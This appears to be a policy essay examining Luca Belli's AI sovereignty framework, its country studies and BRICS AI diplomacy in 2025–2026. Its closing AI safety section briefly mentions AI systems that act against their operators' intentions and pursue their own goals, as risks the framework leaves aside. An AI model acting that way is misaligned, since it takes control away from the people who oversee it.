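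Aifang Ma's 2024 article describes a "mix of restrictive and facilitative modalities" in China, meaning that the state both limits AI companies and helps them. Belli (2024), in *BRICS countries and AI sovereignty*, groups the two together because he counts market incentives and public infrastructure as forms of regulation. For example, under China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, providers whose services can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, while the state promises to encourage domestic chips and shared computing power. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, also combines support for AI research and infrastructure with closer monitoring of risks. Belli's 2023 paper adds that the Chinese state also helps by regularly buying domestic software.

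Russia is the hardest case for the project because Belli's definition of AI sovereignty covers a state's capacity to develop and regulate AI but not what the state does with it. A government could improve on most of the enablers and use the added capacity to watch its citizens. *How are BRICS countries building AI sovereignty?* (Belli, 2025) cites an article by Ignatov and Kerimi as an example of how a government can co-opt AI sovereignty for "securitisation and control agendas". That description fits Russia's policies on data localisation and a separable internet. Technological sovereignty has also been a stated principle of Russia's national AI strategy since 2019.

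Melody Musoni and Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze write in Belli and Gaspar's volume that the framework "applies squarely" to South Africa. In 2023 the country had no AI law, national AI strategy or national cybersecurity strategy. Musoni and Snail ka Mtuze take a rights-based approach, but the scattered policies they found were not based on rights and dealt almost entirely with economic growth. They recommend strengthening data governance first, testing AI rules in regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials), and following the African human rights commission's resolution on AI and UNESCO's ethics recommendation. They also want more women to gain digital skills. In 2024 the communications department published a framework for a national AI policy.

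### A list that keeps changing

These studies do not all use the same list of enablers. Vipra uses nine, because CyberBRICS added digital public infrastructure in 2024. Musoni and Snail ka Mtuze had suggested adding it a year earlier, along with a market for AI products. They saw little reason for anyone to invest without such a market.

By August 2026 there were twelve. Belli and Bhinder, in *Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, kept the original eight and added four:

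- **Cognitive-informational resilience:** the ability to notice and resist attempts by foreign companies or governments to steer public debate and policy.
- **Finance:** access to capital for expensive, long-term projects.
- **Industry and supply chains:** including chips and critical minerals.
- **Technical standards:** the capacity to help write them.

This version no longer lists digital public infrastructure as an enabler. Belli and Bhinder discuss it separately, warning that a public payment or identity system may still run on a foreign company's cloud. They also combine the twelve enablers with five types of action, such as regulation and industrial policy, in a matrix of sixty cells, each containing suggested measures. They say they used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to help specify the matrix's contents and reviewed the results.

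A month later, *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026), a Carnegie essay, returned to eight layers. It combines minerals with energy and cognitive resilience with education, and discusses finance and standards without making them layers. The last layer, which in 2023 was an "appropriate regulatory framework", is now "AI safety frameworks". It is also narrower. In 2023 it included ethics, data protection and discrimination, whereas the essay describes it in terms of robust and predictable models that meet domestic standards. Regulation is now something a government applies to every layer. This fits the idea of a stack better, since Belli had always argued that telecoms and data rules affect AI as much as an AI law does. But it also means that a country's 2023 result on the last layer can't be compared with its 2026 result.

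### No weights, thresholds or scores

None of these versions has an established method for turning findings into a verdict. KASE has no weights to show whether computing matters more than literacy, and no level at which a country passes. Vipra sorts India's policies into promising precursors, opportunities for improvement and fundamental shortcomings, and treats these as points on a continuum. Computing policy is in the first group and cybersecurity in the second, but the framework has no way to determine whether the strength makes up for the weakness.

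Belli's arguments support two conflicting ways to judge a country overall. If every layer depends on the others, the weakest should limit the whole stack. Yet he and Bhinder also advise governments to choose which dependencies they can tolerate, which makes sense only if strength in one layer can partly compensate for weakness in another. A country that scored five out of five on electricity and one on computing would get one overall if the weakest layer set the limit, and three if the two scores were averaged.

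KASE can therefore show where a country is weak, and it does this well for Brazil and India. It cannot rank the two or establish whether Brazil controls more of its AI in 2026 than it did in 2023. Two careful researchers could also reach different verdicts on the same country, with no rule for deciding between them. A single score would hide the gaps the framework is meant to reveal, but even a simple scale for each enabler, with a description of each level, would make the country studies easier to compare and challenge.

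Belli and Bhinder may be heading that way. They reject the idea that the enablers are "technocratic checklists", but propose that governments pilot the matrix to assess their own maturity, which would make outside checks important. In the Carnegie essay, Belli suggests simpler tests for any project described as sovereign: whether it increases the country's ability to make independent choices, reduces its dependence on one supplier, and stays open without creating new vulnerabilities. These tests are useful for individual projects, such as Brazil's cloud, but they don't assess a country as a whole.

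### Control for whom?

Divij Joshi, an Indian lawyer and researcher at University College London, published the earliest response in the same 2023 volume. Joshi finds the framework pragmatic and useful, and agrees that a community needs autonomy to decide how it develops and governs AI, but doubts that this is enough. He argues that debates about digital sovereignty concentrate on freeing a country from foreign interference and pay little attention to democracy, trust and participation at home.

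His evidence from India is persuasive. India adopted strong net neutrality rules and, as Belli and Bhinder note with approval, bans zero-rating. But in March 2023 five companies had 98.37% of its broadband subscribers, and one of them, Reliance Jio, had about 439 million. Keeping foreign platforms from dominating the network did not prevent concentration among domestic companies. Indian policy papers also treat data about people as a raw material for AI, and the 2023 data protection law exempts some publicly available personal data, which seems to permit companies to collect it from the web for training. A government could count this as progress on the data enabler, even though the people concerned would have no say. Joshi prefers indigenous data sovereignty, in which communities have authority over data about themselves.

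Belli has moved some way towards this view without answering Joshi directly. In the August 2026 report, he and Bhinder attribute sovereignty to "states and societies" and say that measures against foreign influence must respect freedom of expression. The September essay calls for institutions that manage data in the public interest, but goes back to describing the capacity of "a given country". Joshi also asked for fair working conditions for the low-paid people who label training data and moderate content, but these are not an enabler in any version of the list.

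## What does it want from global AI governance, and do events bear it out?

Belli wants countries that cannot build AI alone to build parts of it together, using open systems that let each country change suppliers. He calls this "cooperative digital sovereignty". BRICS is an obvious place to try it, and in 2026 its members took some steps on AI. But most of those steps came from China, so the other members may end up joining a Chinese system rather than pooling their resources as they intended.

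### The case for pooling

The argument in Belli and Bhinder's August 2026 report starts from the claim that a small number of firms and countries increasingly hold the chips, computing power, leading models and advanced research that AI needs. This gives them leverage over everyone else, since a supplier or its government can raise prices, change the terms or cut off access.

Belli argues in his Carnegie essay of September 2026 that regulation alone does not remove that leverage. A law can make a foreign company explain its model but cannot supply a domestic alternative. Most countries cannot build everything at home, because the most advanced AI takes enormous capital, scarce chips and huge data centres, and the leaders' advantages keep growing. Belli therefore proposes that states buy computing power jointly, share data centres and research networks, and agree on common standards. He wants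 the United Nations and development banks, including the BRICS bank, to help organise this.

Belli and Bhinder define cooperative digital sovereignty by extending Belli's idea of AI sovereignty to all digital systems. They add that countries should benefit from these systems, and they list open-source technology, interoperability and "trusted cooperation" among the means. They base the concept on the right of peoples to self-determination in the UN Charter, but don't claim that international law already recognises a right to digital sovereignty.

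The early steps of this argument are hard to dispute, but the last one is weaker. Ten countries with no advanced chip industry still have none when they cooperate, though they gain lower costs and a stronger position in negotiations with the same suppliers. If one partner has the chips and models, the others may come to depend on it. Belli admits that the hard part is making cooperation last between countries with unequal capabilities and competing interests. His suggestion that shared infrastructure could greatly reduce friction between states is less convincing, because Europe and Russia shared gas pipelines for decades and Russia still cut gas supplies to put pressure on Europe in 2022.

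### Agency, interoperability and openness

The Carnegie essay bases AI sovereignty on three pillars. For example, suppose a health ministry wants an AI system to summarise patients' records.

The first pillar, agency, is the capacity to make real choices while depending on others. The ministry has agency if its staff can judge how well the system works, adapt it to local languages, set conditions for the supplier and replace the supplier if necessary. Belli cares much more about this than about whether the country owns every layer of the technology. In hardware, for example, he would settle for a useful position in the global supply chain.

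Interoperability makes the replacement practical, because the ministry can change suppliers without rebuilding everything if its records and software follow common standards. This requires another supplier to exist, so Belli combines rules on open standards and data portability with public investment in alternatives.

Openness, the third pillar, lowers the cost of starting, because the ministry could run an open model on its own servers. But Belli warns that large companies often build open components into closed products and keep most of the value. A country also remains dependent if nobody there can modify or audit the open models it uses. He therefore wants "strategic openness", in which the state invests in skills and infrastructure as well as using free software.

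### "Sovereign AI" as a sales term

Belli wants governments to use the pillars to detect "sovereignty-washing", which means calling a project sovereign when it leaves the country dependent on others. His examples are local cloud services that rely on foreign providers and "national" AI systems built on models that someone else controls. His three tests, for independent choice, lock-in and openness, would expose many such projects. For example, if a foreign company built a data centre on national soil for the health ministry, the records would stay in the country, but the project would fail the lock-in test if only that company could maintain the system or move the records elsewhere.

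In *Analysing the AI Sovereignty Debate through the Experience of BRICS Countries* (Belli, 2025), Belli writes that AI companies enthusiastically took up the term "AI sovereignty" after he and Gaspar presented their volume in Kyoto in October 2023. He complains that two American companies, the chip designer Nvidia and the cloud provider Oracle, argued that governments "merely need purchasing their products and services" to become sovereign.

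The passages he quotes support this for Oracle, which presents its cloud as the way to "achieve AI sovereignty". They do not really support it for Nvidia, whose February 2024 blog post defines sovereign AI as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. That is close to Belli's own list. Nvidia does profit when countries build that infrastructure with its chips. More importantly, its definition covers only the production of AI, whereas Belli's also requires the capacity to understand and regulate it.

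### The 2025 Leaders' Statement

The nearest thing to an official version of Belli's programme is the Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence, which BRICS adopted at its Rio summit in July 2025. The leaders agreed on guidelines, with no binding duties, for non-military AI only. Four of their positions matter most here:

- **The United Nations:** It should be at the centre of AI governance, and countries should avoid fragmented or duplicate efforts "at all costs".
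- **The right to regulate:** Every country may make its own rules and develop its own research capacity and technological autonomy.
- **Open source:** The leaders encourage open models, especially specialised ones that use few resources, and want researchers to be able to audit AI systems.
- **Fair access:** Poorer countries should be able to obtain AI technology, critical components and finance, and technical standards should not keep them out of the market.

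In his 2025 introduction to the project's country studies, Belli calls the Statement "a critical juncture" and a challenge to rules that rich countries and multinational companies dominate. His summary is more forceful than the Statement itself. He writes that the leaders want to prevent a "race to the bottom" and stresses the need to confront monopolistic practices, but neither phrase appears in the Statement. The leaders ask for markets that encourage competition and avoid distortions.

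He also warns that such statements need critical analysis to establish how far "the words reflect reality". The following year provided a good test.

### BRICS diplomacy in 2026

India chaired BRICS in 2026, while a war involving Iran divided the members. The foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May but could not agree on a joint statement, so India issued a chair's statement instead, according to an Al Jazeera report quoted in *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026). The leaders adopted the New Delhi Declaration by consensus on 12 September, after negotiations over differences between Iran and the United Arab Emirates, according to Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026).

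These disputes matter for AI because BRICS works by consensus, so disagreement over an unrelated war can block an AI agreement. In the 2025 article, Belli described the variety within BRICS as an asset that makes the group a "laboratory" for AI governance. That may be true of national laws, which each country can try separately, but it is much less true of joint projects. Belli expected enlargement to increase the group's bargaining power, but it has also given members more to disagree about.

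The Declaration's language on AI itself was general. According to Zhang (2026), in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, the leaders recognised "immense opportunities" for growth and development. They also called for international cooperation to make AI accessible, safe, secure, inclusive and reliable.

Members had taken a more practical step in July, when they signed an agreement in Bengaluru to work together on standards. China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026) describes the agreement as the group's first collective attempt to set international AI standards. It is close to what Belli recommends, but its value depends on whether the members then propose standards together.

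The larger initiatives came from China. On 17 July, Xi Jinping announced the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Li, 2026, *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*). By late July it had 29 participating countries, including Brazil, according to Farinelli (2026) in *Brasil adere a iniciativa da China para regulação da Inteligência Artificial*. At the New Delhi summit on 13 September, Xi offered BRICS a five-point plan. Raj (2026), in *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push*, lists an open-source AI community first, with cooperation on large language models and training programmes. The plan also includes a shared cloud platform for digital skills and industry, and Chinese help with smart factories and their standards.

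The other members did not quickly accept Xi's AI proposal. The Declaration did not explicitly endorse it, according to *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S.*, the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's summary of a Japan Times story. Two months later, *China quer ampliar IA aberta no BRICS* (Fischer, 2026) still discussed the community as a proposal that Brazil could use to develop its own technology. China will chair BRICS in 2027 and will probably return to the subject.

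So events support Belli's view that these governments want to cooperate on AI, but not yet his hope that they will pool resources as partners. None of these initiatives involves several members jointly buying computing power or owning a data centre. China also set up a centre for AI cooperation with BRICS, which Xi announced in 2024. China Daily reports that the centre has held 55 events matching AI companies with one another and trained 105 senior officials from 58 countries, an average of fewer than two per country.

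The new organisation is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 Statement, in which the leaders agreed that duplicate efforts must always be avoided. A year later, China founded this separate body outside the United Nations, and Brazil, which had hosted the Rio summit, joined it. China could answer that the Statement accepts "complementary" frameworks alongside the UN. Even so, its decision is an example of the kind of gap between words and practice that Belli told readers to look for.

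### One dependence for another?

In June 2026 Celso Amorim, a senior adviser to Brazil's president, told a conference in Rio that the Global South must respond to the AI race between the United States and China through BRICS (Patrick, 2026, *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race*). This is a strange remedy because China is the strongest member of BRICS.

There is a reasonable case for accepting China's offer anyway. Specialists quoted in Correio do Povo's *Brasil deve aproveitar aliança com China para soberania digital em IA* see the new organisation as an opportunity for the Global South. If the health ministry downloads an open Chinese model and runs it on its own servers, the developer cannot take that copy back. Having a choice between American and Chinese suppliers also improves the ministry's bargaining position with both.

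Even with an open model, the ministry would need chips, updates and people who understand the system, and China could become the main source of all three. China could also keep its best models for itself. *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering restrictions on its own models while Xi was promoting open ones abroad. Chinese official commentary also indicated that the country should limit access to the most powerful features. There may be good security reasons for such limits, but the countries relying on those models would have no say in them.

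By Belli's tests, the open-source community would increase members' independence if they could combine its models with other countries' chips and clouds and had the staff to adapt them. The shared cloud platform is more doubtful, since moving away from a cloud is usually harder than replacing a model. Belli and Bhinder warn that open models can reproduce dependency when the computing and cloud layers underneath remain concentrated, and their argument applies to non-American companies too.

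Some critics would drop sovereignty as a goal. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, prefers "managed interdependence". In practice this differs little from Belli's position, since he now writes that true sovereignty lies in "the deliberate and strategic management of interdependence". Both reject self-sufficiency. Belli keeps the older word because he thinks abandoning it would ignore legitimate worries about dependency, control and who gets the profits. The word also gives him a stronger argument for public investment. But it appeals just as much to governments that mainly want to control their own citizens.

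### Sovereignty as a licence for control

Belli acknowledges that governments can use AI sovereignty as a means of control, and he has cited Russia as an example. In the 2025 article, he says that Russia's emphasis on security may leave consumer protection and liability for AI underdeveloped and could hold back civilian innovation.

The Leaders' Statement leaves plenty of room for the same thing elsewhere. In a passage on fake content, the leaders list "incitement of social unrest" and loss of trust in public institutions among the threats, and promise tools to flag disinformation quickly. They mention privacy but not freedom of expression. A government that regards criticism as unrest could cite this passage to justify removing a protest video.

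Belli replies that sovereignty belongs to peoples as well as states, and that it requires openness. He also wants audits of high-risk systems and a role for civil society in governance. Openness rules out isolation, so Russia's attempt to build a separable internet would fail his tests. But the tests can still permit surveillance. An interior ministry could run open-source facial recognition on domestic servers, with two competing suppliers and good security. The project would pass all three tests because it increases the state's choices, avoids lock-in and stays open, even if the police used it to identify protesters. A fourth test, on whether the people affected can challenge the system, would fix much of this problem.

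### How independent is the project?

The project has partners in Russia and China, but it explicitly criticizes Russia. Its tone on China depends more on where the work appears. In the Oxford volume on personal data, Gaspar and Belli write that Chinese security laws give the state broad access to data with too little independent oversight. Belli's 2025 article on AI sovereignty is much gentler on China. He published it in *Zhongguo Wangxin*, a magazine under China's internet regulator, and presented it at the World Internet Conference that November.

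In the English preprint, Belli describes China's system as a "dual-track" strategy that combines strong regulation with industrial support. He says that political and social stability drive the regulation, and that the model reduces technological dependence. He does not mention censorship or surveillance in China, although he mentions surveillance technologies in the section on India and weak consumer protection in the section on Russia. He does not criticize South Africa either. He credits it with a rights-based approach and cites Musoni and Snail ka Mtuze, who found that its scattered AI policies were not based on rights.

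This suggests that anyone who wants the project's view of the Chinese state should read the legal studies before the article in the Chinese magazine. It does not show that Chinese partners influence the project's findings. Most people who wrote the first book's country reports did not work at partner institutions, and American foundations have paid for part of the centre's work.

A similar caution applies to the August 2026 report. Bhinder is a director at the Digital Cooperation Organization, which issued the report, and five of the eight reviewers also work there. The report recommends a permanent platform for cooperative digital sovereignty, run by the same organisation. This may be a good idea, but the organisation is partly arguing for its own role.

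### AI safety

Belli treats AI safety mainly as a condition for using other people's technology with confidence. In the Carnegie essay, he argues that "AI safety frameworks", his layer for robust and predictable models, let a state adopt open systems without exposing its critical infrastructure. Belli and Bhinder similarly advise governments to treat AI safety, cybersecurity and resistance to manipulation as strategic questions of sovereignty.

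The essay discusses neither loss of control, in which people cannot stop AI systems that act against their operators' intentions, nor catastrophic misuse, such as AI help with biological weapons. The 2025 article goes a little further on misuse, warning that criminals can use AI to launch attacks with unprecedented speed and scale. It also cites the AI Risk Repository, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology catalogue that includes both weapons development and AI systems pursuing their own goals, but Belli does not discuss either risk himself.

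The BRICS leaders address these matters briefly. They want humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight", and call for safeguards against fraud, computer attacks and data manipulation. They also urge caution about artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. They warn specifically that a few actors might control it, which would increase inequality and dependence, but do not say what should happen if nobody controlled it.

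Some supporters of the BRICS approach consider safety a distraction. Jiang Qingquan, a BRICS researcher at Xiamen University of Technology, told China Daily that global discussions have often fixated on security risks, and that access should come before regulation. Belli does not go that far, since his framework has included regulation and safety from the start. Many of his recommendations would also help with the more serious risks, because a state that can test and understand a model is better able to notice when it is dangerous.

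The two aims conflict over openness. The health ministry benefits from an open model because no foreign company can withdraw it. For the same reason, nobody can recall the model if it turns out to help people attack hospitals' computers. Belli's third test is whether a project stays open without creating new vulnerabilities, but he gives no rule for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. National standards cannot settle this either, since a model released in one country is soon available in all of them.
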